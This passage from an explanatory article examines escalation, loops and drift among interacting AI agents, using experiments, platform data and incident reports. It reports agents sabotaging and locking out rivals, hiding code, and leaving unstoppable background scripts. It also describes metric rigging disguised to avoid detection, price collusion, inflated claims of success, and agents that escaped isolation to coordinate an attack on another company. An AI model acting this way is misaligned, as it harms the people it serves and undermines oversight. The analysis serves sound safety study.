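A correct answer doesn't prove that the agent still acts for the bakery. Several of the models Menon and colleagues tested identified the right goal but failed to pursue it, so the developer also needs to check the agent's messages and actions. The tests that Naous and colleagues gave to models playing the user distinguish the two kinds of drift. A model drifts from its role when it answers its own question and from its task when it accepts a change of subject.

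Task drift is easiest to measure when actions have a price. Menon and colleagues use

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M)/T

where A is the money in investments that serve the goal, M is the money in investments that work against it, and T is the total budget. The result is 0 if all the money serves the goal and 1 if none of it does and the agent has invested everything. If the bakery's agent has $1,000, spends $700 on flour and $100 on the loyalty card, and keeps the rest, its drift is 0.2.

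Coding agents rarely have such a convenient measure. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes a program that looks for signs such as prolonged exploration of the code or switching back and forth between actions. These signs can reveal a stalled task but may miss an agent making steady progress on the wrong one. Work on the loyalty card, for example, could move smoothly from design to printing, and only a comparison with the baker's instructions would show that it should never have started.

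## Escalation between agents with conflicting aims

An agent can keep to its role and task and still end up in a runaway loop if another agent's task conflicts with its own. In the dispute over late flour, the bakery's agent tries to keep costs down and the mill's agent tries to collect what the mill is owed, so each can escalate just by doing its job.

### A rule for escalation

Suppose that each side answers the other's last move with one g times as strong. If a(t) is the strength of move t, then

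a(t+1) = g·a(t)

Suppose the bakery's agent starts by withholding $100. With g = 1.5, the mill's agent adds a fee of $150, the bakery's agent withholds another $225, and the mill's agent adds $337.50. With g = 0.7, those three replies are $70, $49 and $34.30. The tenth reply is about $5,800 in the first case and less than $3 in the second.

The reply rate R counts messages, and g measures their strength. Two agents that take turns can't have an R above 1, but their moves can still get stronger until one side has no stronger move left.

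The two sides may have different values of g, in which case the outcome depends on the product of the two. If the mill's agent has a g of 1.5 and the bakery's agent has 0.6, the product is 0.9, and the moves run $100, $150, $90, $135, $81. The dispute slowly dies away. A business usually controls only its own agent, but restraining that agent can be enough to end a dispute. The restrained side is at a disadvantage, though, because each of the mill's moves is 1.5 times as large as the bakery's move before it.

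### How misreading raises g

An agent sees what its rival does but not the instructions behind it, so it can misjudge how hostile the rival is. Suppose both agents try to calm the dispute by replying with 0.9 times the hostility they perceive, but each reads the other's moves as 1.4 times as hostile as they are. Then g is 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26, and hostility grows by about a quarter with every reply.

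People make this kind of mistake too. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues tried to explain why two children who trade blows often both insist that the other hit harder. They had six pairs of volunteers trade pushes on each other's fingers, and concluded that both sides honestly report what they feel and that escalation is a natural by-product of how the brain processes force. Language models don't share that biology, but any consistent overestimate has the same effect on g.

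The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) reports that models in repeated games generally play tit-for-tat, rarely defecting first but responding in kind if provoked. That corresponds to a g of 1, at which a dispute neither grows nor dies out, so a single accidental defection could keep two such agents punishing each other indefinitely.

A dispute may continue even when g is below 1 if each agent suspects the other will escalate. If g is 0.7 and each agent adds $30 to every reply as a precaution, the moves settle at 30/(1 − 0.7), or $100, rather than shrinking to zero.

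### Three agents and one program

Anthropic staged a conflict of this kind in its August 2026 research on groups of agents. Three copies of one Claude model each had a virtual machine, and a fourth machine held a software backend written in Python. One agent had instructions to migrate the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic observed each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model.

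Each agent would have seen someone else's work repeatedly replace its own, which is also what deliberate interference would look like. All the models soon treated the other agents as saboteurs and sabotaged them in return, with increasingly aggressive methods. They shut down each other's programs, cut off each other's access and disguised their own code.

Scripts carried out some of the sabotage by repeatedly looking for rival programs and stopping them. Such a script can keep a conflict going without another turn from any model, so a limit on the agents' turns would not stop it.

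Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

| Ending | Definition | Likely result for the three users |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locks the others out | One gets the requested language, and nobody asks the other two |
| Passivity | All but one agent refuse to take part | The same, without a lockout |
| Truce | All agents agree to stand down or to settle it another way | The choice goes to a person, or the agents make it themselves |
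| No settlement | The conflict is still going after four hours | Nobody gets a stable program |

With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 episodes (98 percent) ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

Anthropic attributes the older models' record to their repeated failure to consider the other agents' goals. In many of the successful episodes, the agents recognised that they had conflicting instructions and were not under attack. They then apologised in notes or in the messages attached to their code changes, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in. One agent running on Opus 4.8 wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", referring to a disguised background program.

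An apology alone would be weak evidence that a conflict is over. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents how a round of a game had gone, let them apologise and then had them choose whether to cooperate. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its partner had exploited it but kept defecting, even when the partner cooperated. Apologies that came with compensation were followed by mutual cooperation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not for Claude Opus 4.8 or Mistral. In the migration conflict, checking whether the scripts have stopped running is a better test of a truce.

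### Force first, truce later

In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent ended the conflict by locking the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a commentary on the experiment, notes that these episodes count as truces. The 98 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how peaceful the episodes were before they ended.

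This order of events makes sense if skill and restraint are separate. A more capable agent can find and carry out a lockout sooner, perhaps before it has worked out why its work keeps disappearing. Once the lockout stops the overwriting, the agent has a chance to examine what the others were doing and discover that they had instructions of their own. In one episode, an agent running on Mythos Preview considered revoking the others' access. It noted this could harm "real colleagues" but weighed that against "an infinite deploy war", so it may have seen force as a way to end the loop. Anthropic didn't test this explanation, but it warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly without being better at coordinating.

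In the model, an opening move can be strong even when g is low. A dispute that opens at $1,000 with a g of 0.7 shrinks with each reply, but it takes seven replies to fall below $100. On a live system, an hour's lockout could lose a business its orders for the day, even if a sincere-looking apology followed.

A truce can also fail the people the agents work for. In several episodes, agents running on Mythos 5 held a tournament to decide which programming language performed best. In one, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and abandoned their users' instructions. Anthropic also had three to eight agents compete as sellers. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, which ended their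 conflict at the expense of any customers.

The Rust tournament produced a decision, but the agents had no authority to make it. A person or a supervisor with real control over the machines needed to choose the language. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent was named chief executive but did not have that control.

### A flood without a hostile message

Agents can also escalate without communicating. In another experiment in the same work, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents soon set up background programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

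Suppose ten bakeries' agents want delivery slots from a mill, which picks one request at random each second and accepts it. If each agent asks once a second, each has a 10 percent chance of getting the next slot. An agent that doubles its rate raises its chance to 2 in 11, or 18 percent, and lowers everyone else's to 9 percent. When the others double their rates too, each agent's chance returns to 10 percent, but the mill now receives 20 requests a second. Each further round of doubling doubles the traffic again and leaves the agents no better off.

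This is escalation with a g of 2, although no agent has threatened another or needs to know that the others exist. Each sees only that the mill has refused its request. The feedback runs through the queue, so a monitor that checks messages for hostility would not detect it. Growing delays between retries would help, because a refusal would then make the next request come later instead of sooner.

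Using the same model for every agent probably makes floods more likely. In an early version of an experiment in which agents built a game, 18 out of 30 independently chose the same name for a branch of the code. Agents this similar may also all decide at once to respond to a full queue by asking more often.

### War games

Early research on escalation between agents used simulated wars. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight agents run fictional countries for 14 turns. On each turn, the agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack. They ran ten simulations for each of five models in each of three starting situations.

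All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the game. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Every model also built up its military, even though it could disarm. Nuclear strikes were rare except with GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training. They made up about 7 percent of its actions.

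A constant g would produce steady growth, but in some of these simulations escalation jumped by more than half in a single turn after quieter periods, so the response rule is a poor guide to when an agent will make a drastic move. Rivera and colleagues warn that their prompts probably affected the results. All five models are also now obsolete.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the peaceful starting situation with a small Mistral model. When they told it to write down ideas for de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76. The last day's score fell less, from 11.1 to 6.5, and so rose from 1.7 to 2.4 times the average. The instruction therefore seems to have lowered the level of conflict without stopping its growth. The study didn't measure whether the countries met their goals,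 so an agent that gave in to every demand would have scored very well.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the best-known recent war games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear powers, and each model played one of those games against a copy of itself. Both sides chose their moves at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield.

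After a move at the nuclear level, which could be a threat, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. Payne describes counter-escalation as the typical response, but the other 75 percent could include opponents that stayed at the same level, so we can't tell from this figure how far g was above 1. The models sometimes reduced their violence, but they never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

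Escalation depended heavily on which models were playing. In a crisis over an alliance, Claude and Gemini threatened strategic nuclear attack in a 16-turn game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same crisis for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. GPT-5.2's restraint did not serve it well against other models, which beat it in every game without a deadline.

GPT-5.2's median peak on Payne's escalation scale, where 1,000 is all-out war, was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. It won 75 percent of the games with a deadline. Those games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

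*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tests the effect of deadlines more cleanly. Two agents repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended at the first attack. Each agent's best outcome was to attack while the other did nothing, and its worst was to be attacked while doing nothing. When the agents didn't know how long the game could last, 65 percent of games ended in an attack. When they knew the limit was ten periods, all of them ended that way. A turn budget might therefore make a dispute worse if the agents know about it, because they have less reason to cooperate near the end.

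Chupilkin's results also show that conflict can begin without provocation. In the games with no known end, nearly all the attacks came in the first period, when neither agent had anything to respond to, so the response rule can't explain them. In their written reasoning, the agents often gave fear of being attacked first as a motive. Letting the agents send messages reduced the share of games with an attack to 42.5 percent, even though the messages weren't binding.

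Adding a third agent raised the share of games with an attack from 65 to 81.3 percent. Most of the increase could come from having one more agent that might attack, rather than from each agent becoming more aggressive. If two agents who decide independently produce an attack in 65 percent of games, three would do so in about 79 percent.

### What the rules of a game contribute

Payne's game rewards escalation because the side that makes the stronger move gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a side that gains enough territory wins. In a dispute between two businesses over a late flour delivery, a stronger move can lose both of them money, so their agents would have less reason to keep escalating.

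The game also included accidents, which sometimes raised a nuclear-level move by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. This is a sensible way to introduce misreading, but a forum post titled *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that accidents could only make moves stronger. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen an extreme move short of all-out war, and the game ended before it could explain the mistake.

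Counting by game also makes a fairly uncommon move look almost universal. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 moves across both sides. If each move had an independent 10 percent chance of being a tactical nuclear strike, about 96 percent of games would include at least one. The real moves weren't independent, but the example shows why "95 percent of games" doesn't mean the models chose nuclear weapons on most moves.

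The replies to Payne disagree about what caused the escalation. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) attribute it to the training text, since published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. They also argue that games between models are evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a crisis.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes from the players' goals instead. In their game, two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute repeatedly found ways to avoid war, even after one of them received new tactical weapons. When they told that country to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson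 ran each version only a few times, so they can't tell which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out.

If an agent's goals affect how far it escalates a dispute, the wording of a business agent's instructions could matter a great deal. "Recover the full cost of the late delivery" leaves less room to settle than "agree on fair compensation and ask me if you can't". The second instruction also lets the agent refer the dispute to a person instead of having to win or give in.

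A few runs are a weak basis for any of these explanations, because a model often answers the same question differently from one run to the next. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put each of its questions to eight models five times. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. These were single questions with no opponent to respond, so they measure how a model might open a conflict but not how the conflict might escalate.

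### From staged conflicts to real ones

The rate of escalation between deployed agents depends on two things:

rate = (share of encounters with conflicting aims) × (share of those that escalate)

The migration experiment staged a conflict in every run, so its results don't establish how common sabotage is in real projects, where conflicts may be rare. Suppose that half of all conflicts over shared software turn into sabotage. If one project in 100 gives its agents incompatible instructions, sabotage affects one project in 200. If one in 10,000 does, it affects one in 20,000.

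Its second share may not apply in other settings either. As *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out, the researchers also gave the agents the administrator rights that the agents used to lock each other out, and every agent was a Claude model. Anthropic was inspired by behaviour it had seen in a real deployment, but doesn't report how often that behaviour occurred.

The experiment is more useful as a guide to warning signs. Agents overwrote each other's work before they interfered with each other's access, so a developer could watch for two agents repeatedly undoing each other's changes and then call in a person. Counting those reversals across many ordinary projects would also begin to provide the missing figure for how often such conflicts arise.

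## What deployed agent platforms show

Nobody knows how often software agents sabotage each other when no researcher has arranged the conflict, or how often they fall into endless thanks, repetition or drift. The best evidence would be a count of runaway loops among all the exchanges on a working platform, but nobody seems to have published one. The available evidence is a test on live agents, data from a public platform, observers' notes on a long-running group of agents, an investigation of one serious incident and a much-repeated story about a huge bill. Only the platform data could help estimate rates, because only it includes the many exchanges in which nothing went wrong.

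### Four attempts to make agents loop

Shapira and colleagues began studying loops after a false alarm. Two of their agents were answering each other on Discord, a chat service, when the agents' owner panicked and shut one down. It turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages and getting the agents to write more.

In February 2026, the researchers then tried four times to cause a real loop in Ash, an agent running on the model Kimi K2.5. They did this through a person who was not Ash's owner. This person first asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash found one recently changed file, waited about three minutes, reported that the files were stable and stopped.

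The second request was designed to cause a loop. It asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and also watch that file for changes, so each check would create a new change to check. Ash handed the job to two background scripts with no termination condition, announced that the setup was complete and stopped. When asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to shut down, but it then offered to build a larger version and left the two scripts running.

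For the third attempt, Ash contacted another agent, Flux, to compare notes on their projects. Discord labelled Flux's own messages with its user ID, and Flux treated them as coming from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code publicly to compare it with the supposed copy's. Ash correctly described the mistake but did nothing about it. After about six minutes, Flux worked out what had happened and ended the conversation.

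Only the fourth attempt, the relay with compulsory follow-up questions, produced a lasting exchange, which ran for at least nine days. The agents designed a coordination protocol and saved it as a reusable set of instructions, and Flux scheduled a task to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

The relay shows that one request from a stranger can start an exchange that continues beyond any use to the owner. It is weak evidence that agents start such exchanges themselves, because a person asked for this one and told the agents to keep it going. Its 60,000 tokens would cost at most 90 cents at $15 per million, the price assumed earlier for written text. If the agents wrote all of those tokens, they exchanged about 200 messages of 300 tokens each, or 22 a day. If the total also counts rereading the history, they exchanged only about 20 messages.

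The forgotten scripts may be the more worrying result. Ash and Flux both turned a short request into an endless process. A turn limit would have done little to stop those processes or the sabotage scripts in the migration conflict.

### Reply rates on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-style discussion site where only AI agents may post. It gained 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks. Agents can comment on a post or reply to a comment. Researchers measure how far a thread goes by its depth, where a comment on the post has depth 1, a reply to that comment has depth 2, and so on.

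*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports that in Moltbook's early days, 94.6 percent of posts received at least one comment, and the average post received 7.7 direct comments. Only 6.5 percent of comments received a reply, and the average comment received 0.07 replies. No thread went deeper than five levels, whereas human threads on Reddit commonly reach ten or more when a conversation develops.

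The 0.07 is an estimate of the reply rate R for comments. The 7.7 sets the size of the first round, but whether later rounds grow depends on the replies to comments. With an R of 0.07, those 7.7 comments lead to a total of

7.7 / (1 − 0.07) ≈ 8.3 comments

This estimate can't exceed 1, because every reply is also a comment and adds to both the numerator and the denominator of the average. In runaway threads, however, nearly every comment would reply to another comment, so the estimate would be close to 1.

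A much larger dataset gives almost the same result. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) covers 11.25 million comments, of which 6.6 percent replied to another comment. It reports a mean depth of 1.03, which is slightly too low, because with that share of replies the mean must be at least 1.066. The difference is too small to matter here.

The study also measured reciprocity, the share of links between agents that run both ways. If the bakery's agent comments on the mill's post and the mill's agent later comments on one of the bakery's posts, the link is reciprocal. Only 2.69 percent of links were reciprocal, while Holtz reported 19.7 percent for the platform's first three and a half days. Endless exchanges of thanks between pairs of agents would have raised this figure.

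The typical Moltbook thread is therefore far below R = 1, but *Form Without Function* (2026) found at least one thread 47 levels deep. At a reply rate of 0.07, the chance that a comment leads to even ten more levels is less than three in a trillion, so some agents must reply far more often than average. Of about 519,000 threads, 85.6 percent had only direct comments and about 2,345 reached depth 3, so at most one thread in 220 could contain a long chain of replies. This upper limit is the closest available figure to a rate of runaway conversations on an open platform.

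### Repetition that depth misses

Two agents could also thank each other forever in direct comments on the same post, and every comment would still have depth 1. Some enormous threads on Moltbook make this a practical concern. In the data for *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, 3,504 posts, or 0.16 percent of the total, held 52.8 percent of all comments. These posts had an average of about 1,700 comments each, compared with 2.4 for the rest. A handful of agents wrote most of the comments in these threads, and the comments were short and formulaic.

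These threads may be runaway loops, or they may come from programs that post on a timer regardless of what anyone else writes. The difference matters for damping because a rule that discourages replies won't affect programs that post on a timer. A researcher could tell them apart by checking whether the comments stop when the other agents in the thread stop posting.

*Form Without Function* suggests that some agents repeat themselves without a conversation partner. It reports 58,747 cases in which an agent wrote five or more comments in a thread started by another agent, about 25 times the number of threads that reached depth 3. Of the agents that started threads, 91.4 percent never commented under their own posts.

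The same study found that direct comments shared only 3.2 percent of their vocabulary with the post, and concluded that the comments were generic text triggered by the post's position in the feed. Low overlap alone is weak evidence for this, since two short texts can be about the same thing and share few words. For example, "Congratulations, what flour did you use?" is a relevant reply to "Our new rye loaf won a prize", though the two have no words in common.

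Duplicated messages are clearer. In the early data, one message that began "we are drowning in text" appeared 2,623 times, and an offer to "make a few buck" appeared 1,521 times. The offer looks like spam, which can be explained without a theory of attractors, and a filter for identical messages would remove it.

### Schedules and the people behind the agents

Moltbook's low reply rate could reflect how its agents are run more than how they respond to each other. Ash, which also posted on Moltbook, ran on OpenClaw, a program that by default gives an agent a turn every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) examined 34,730 Moltbook threads from the first week and found a median duration of 0.04 hours, or a little over two minutes. An agent that comments and returns half an hour later would usually find the thread over and newer posts in its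 place.

A delay between check-ins lowers R only if a late reply goes unseen or the agent has found something else to comment on by then. Two agents that each check in every 30 minutes and always answer could still exchange 96 messages a day forever.

Owners can raise or lower the count. An owner who tells an agent to comment on Moltbook adds a message that no other agent provoked. If owners prompted half of the replies to comments, the agents' own R would be about 0.035. But owners also stop agents that seem out of control, as Flux's owner did, and on Moltbook that would leave a short, harmless-looking thread. The data may understate what the agents would do if nobody intervened.

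Shapira and colleagues report that people initiated most of the actions in their trial. The agents kept asking for instructions even when told to act on their own, and their scheduled tasks often failed to run. Software faults may partly explain why the agents were so inactive, and later versions could be more active. If Moltbook's agents had similar faults, its early reply rates would underestimate later ones.

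R on Moltbook, as people ran it in early 2026, would have had to rise about fourteenfold to reach 1. It might rise that much on a platform that gave an agent a turn whenever anyone replied to it. The relay between Ash and Flux lasted for days in a chat where each message could prompt a reply.

### The AI Village

The AI Village is a public experiment by AI Digest, a research initiative that follows what AI systems can do. It began with four agents working two hours a day and had 27 working eight hours a day by August 2026. Each agent has its own computer, and they share a group chat and a goal, such as raising money for charity, that changes every one to three weeks. During working hours, the program keeps giving the agents turns even when no one has written to them.

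In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes agents that could ask people to carry out tasks in the physical world. One proposed an artwork visible from space, and another suggested a scavenger hunt instead. The agents then called each other's ideas "brilliant" while adding time capsules, environmental sensors, a dashboard and a schedule spanning 24 time zones. Within five minutes, the plan was too large to carry out. Each addition was reasonable given the one before, so checking messages one at a time would have revealed little wrong.

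False beliefs lasted longer than plans. According to the Village's blog, quoted in Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #4*, a model called o3 invented a contact list of 93 people while the group was organising an event. The belief that the list existed spread to every agent and wasted more than eight hours. Kozobarich describes what may be the same episode, in which agents spent a day searching for a document that didn't exist. When people told them so, the agents treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them. An agent later wrote a history of the Village that called the incident a "formative moment".

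Outside correction can therefore stop a search without changing the belief behind it. The Village's daily closing time has the same weakness. An agent saves a summary of its work after every 40 actions and reads it at the start of its next session, so it can treat an earlier mistake as established fact the following morning.

Agents can also exaggerate a claim as they summarize it, even without new information. During a project on poverty, the agents built an online tool to check eligibility for benefits, and the charity Heifer International sent them a polite, probably automated, rejection. The agents recorded it as evidence that their tool was useful. By the end of the project, they were telling people that the charity was using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

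The Village's chat also contains plenty of simple repetition. In *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, floomf2653 quotes a log in which GLM-5.2 sent Claude Opus 4.6 a security warning about one person's requests on August 6, 2026, and numbered it "Instance #58" of a pattern. The number is GLM-5.2's own count, and the warnings responded to a person's messages, so this was not purely a loop between agents. *The Best Lack All Conviction* describes a day on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced its fourth "false completion", its term for discovering that something it had reported as done was not. It had been looking on its own blog for a reader's comment that was on another agent's blog.

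Agents in the Village also sometimes stop too early. Kozobarich notes that once one agent announces that it is finishing for the day, others do the same. Sonnet 4.5 once quit 80 minutes early after a series of technical failures, and the Village eventually added an automatic reminder for idle agents. Copying can evidently end activity as well as spread it, so a rule that only makes agents quieter would not address early stopping.

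Copying was useful in one case. When the agents competed at computer games, they announced which games they were winning. Others switched to those games and scored more than they would have alone. When the Village's researchers reran the contest without the shared chat, each agent stayed with the first game it tried. This comparison is better evidence than the other stories because it shows what the agents did without each other's messages.

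We can't tell from these stories how often agents fixate. Twenty-seven agents working eight hours each produce 216 agent-hours of activity a day, and observers write about the strange parts. Ten memorable fixations in a year could mean that fixations are rare or that most were too dull to report.

### A message board that drew agents in

A more serious case of activity spreading through messages occurred in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Many were mistakenly given impossible tasks, and some found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared system. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes what followed, based on the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work.

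One agent started the main message board on July 8. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of nearly 60 each. Many early messages were questions and requests, but later ones were mostly shared information and ideas. About 700 of the agents later took part in an attack on another company, Hugging Face.

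Some of the growth from one agent to 1,200 came from new agents arriving, because OpenAI launched more sets of agents on July 10 and 11. The agents also had similar tasks and could have found the board for the same reasons, without being invited. The 1,200 were at most a few percent of the agents launched. The growth therefore doesn't show that the reply rate was well above 1.

METR's data on assignments is better evidence that messages caused activity. One coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some of those agents passed on parts of their work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment that traced back to the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be between about 17 and 48 percent, but even 17 percent would be a lot of influence for one agent.

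The agents also cited each other's behavior in their written reasoning. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, quotes one agent that justified continuing the attack with "peers doing it". Anderson adds that the strength of this effect is still unclear. Agents mostly found the board while already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have needed little persuading.

The exchange wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12. METR doesn't know why so many stopped at once, but it was not because the agents had settled anything. According to Anderson, OpenAI had earlier cleared the original board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. Deleting messages is a poor way to end an exchange like this one, because the agents still have the same problem and the same means of contact.

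### The $47,000 loop

In the best-known story about a runaway loop, two of four agents researching market data asked each other for clarification for eleven days, and the company received a $47,000 bill. The story has appeared in so many articles that it can seem well established.

The $47,000 story traces back to one account. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names the engineer as Teja Kusireddy and the original article as *We Spent $47,000 Running AI Agents in Production*, published by Towards AI. Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, says the story appeared first in an article on Medium, then in one on the news site Tech Startups in November 2025. Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems* contains a condensed first-person version. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for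 Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes the story to GetOnStack, a company that was developing a product to prevent such failures, and warns readers about the story's promotional purpose.

Later writers changed the story as they passed it on. Goryachev tells it as a single task that should have taken an afternoon, and Pan, in *The Closed-Loop Escalation Bug*, gives it a different cause:

| Account | What the two agents did |
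|---|---|
| ZenML | One asked for help, and the other asked it for clarification |
| RapidFlow Automation | An analyzer kept expanding its work, and a verifier kept requesting changes |
| Anhaia | The same, with the verifier repeatedly asking about "section 3.2" |
| Pan | Each passed the conversation to the other as the right place for it |

Anhaia says the first article mentions four agents but doesn't give their roles. The verifier's question about section 3.2 therefore can't have come from that article.

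The weekly costs don't add up to the reported total either. Most versions repeat $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which sum to $25,658 and leave $21,342 unaccounted for. A fifth week could make up the difference, but in ZenML's version the team stopped the system in the fourth. An eleven-day loop also can't explain why the cost rose sevenfold in the second week and sevenfold again in the third, unless something else was growing too.

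A bill of that size is possible. If the agents reread 200,000 tokens on every turn at $3 per million and wrote 300 more at $15 per million, each turn would cost about 60 cents. At that rate, $47,000 would pay for about 78,000 turns, or one every 12 seconds for eleven days. Two fast agents could keep up that pace, but the estimate assumes an unusually long history on every turn and no discount for caching.

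None of these accounts includes an invoice, a usage log or confirmation from the company that charged for the model, so nobody outside the team can check the bill. The six articles repeat the same unverified account, so they don't corroborate it. The story is a fair illustration of what could happen to a system without a spending limit, but it shouldn't count as a measured case. A usage log with the time and token count of each call would settle most of the questions, and Kusireddy's team could publish one with little effort.

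## Hard limits on turns, tokens and who may reply

A spending limit is the simplest protection against a bill like the $47,000 one. At the rate estimated for that story, a $500 limit would have stopped the two agents in under three hours instead of eleven days. A hard limit works without any judgment about whether a conversation is still useful, but only if it measures the right quantity.

### What each limit counts

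A turn budget caps the number of turns, but toolkits define "turn" differently. The *Runner* reference page for OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, defines a turn as one call to the model plus any tool calls that follow. If the mill's agent checks the stock, looks up the price and then writes its quote, it may use three turns to send the bakery one message.

LangGraph, a toolkit from LangChain, counts super-steps toward its limit, and each super-step can include several operations running in parallel. The developer nirgi, in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, describes a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls under a limit of 50. A reply in the thread explains that each model call takes one super-step, as does each batch of parallel tool calls. The run therefore took only about 33 to 35 super-steps.

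Code that a developer adds around the agent can use up the same limit. The reply's formula, slightly simplified, is

model calls allowed = (limit − a) / (b + 2)

where a is the number of added steps that run once and b is the number that run with every model call. A limit of 50 allows 25 model calls with no added steps. One check at the start and another before each model call reduce that to 16, so a developer who adds a safety monitor may find that the agent no longer finishes long tasks.

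Limiting the number of model calls doesn't limit the number of actions an agent can take. The *maxIterations* reference page for TanStack, another toolkit, warns that a single iteration can still produce many parallel tool calls. An agent limited to ten model calls could send 200 emails if it requested twenty in each call.

Token and money limits track cost more closely than turn limits do, because agents reread more text on later turns. But they do little to stop cheap loops. The nine-day relay between Ash and Flux cost at most 90 cents at the prices assumed earlier, so no reasonable spending limit would have stopped it.

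A time limit would have stopped the relay and can also end a deadlock, but it depends on when the program checks the clock. One example in nirgi's thread sets a 30-second deadline but checks it only before each model call. If a tool hangs for an hour, the program won't check the deadline again until the tool returns, so tools need their own time limits.

### Names and defaults

| Toolkit | Setting | What it counts | Default |
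|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | recursion_limit (recursionLimit in JavaScript) | Super-steps in one run | 25 in JavaScript, disputed for Python |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | max_turns | Model calls in one run | 10 |
| OpenClaw | maxPingPongTurns | Replies after one agent messages another | 5 |
| AutoGen (2025) | max_turns | Agents' turns in one team run | No limit |
| CrewAI (2025) | max_iter | One agent's attempts at a task | 20 |

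OpenAI's reference gives the default only as a named constant. The figure of 10 comes from Tessl's *core agents*, an independent guide to the toolkit.

LangChain's JavaScript documentation gives LangGraph's default limit as 25 super-steps, and its *recursion_limit* gives the same number for Python. But *When a loop will not stop*, a krishnaik.in tutorial for version 1.2 of the Python toolkit, describes the default as "far higher", so a developer who wants a particular limit should set it explicitly.

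OpenClaw has the lowest default limit, and owners can set it from 0 to 5. The limit applies to messages that agents send each other with OpenClaw's own tool. It wouldn't cover agents that meet in an outside chat channel, as Ash and Flux did.

Even an explicit limit may not take effect. In the forum thread *I had set recursion_limit=100, but got error “Recursion limit of 25 reached*, users concluded that other software had overwritten the setting. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, a developer named rkauf reports that a limit of 100 worked on a local machine but reverted to 25 on LangChain's servers. These mistakes only cut work short, but the same kind of mistake could replace a low limit with a high one. LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* describes a component that deliberately rejects any limit below 25 and uses the next available setting instead, so a developer who asked for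 10 would get at least 25.

The krishnaik.in tutorial includes a simple test program with one step that leads back to itself, which should fail as soon as it reaches the limit. Running that test on the live system, not only on a laptop, would catch all three problems.

### A limit that keeps resetting

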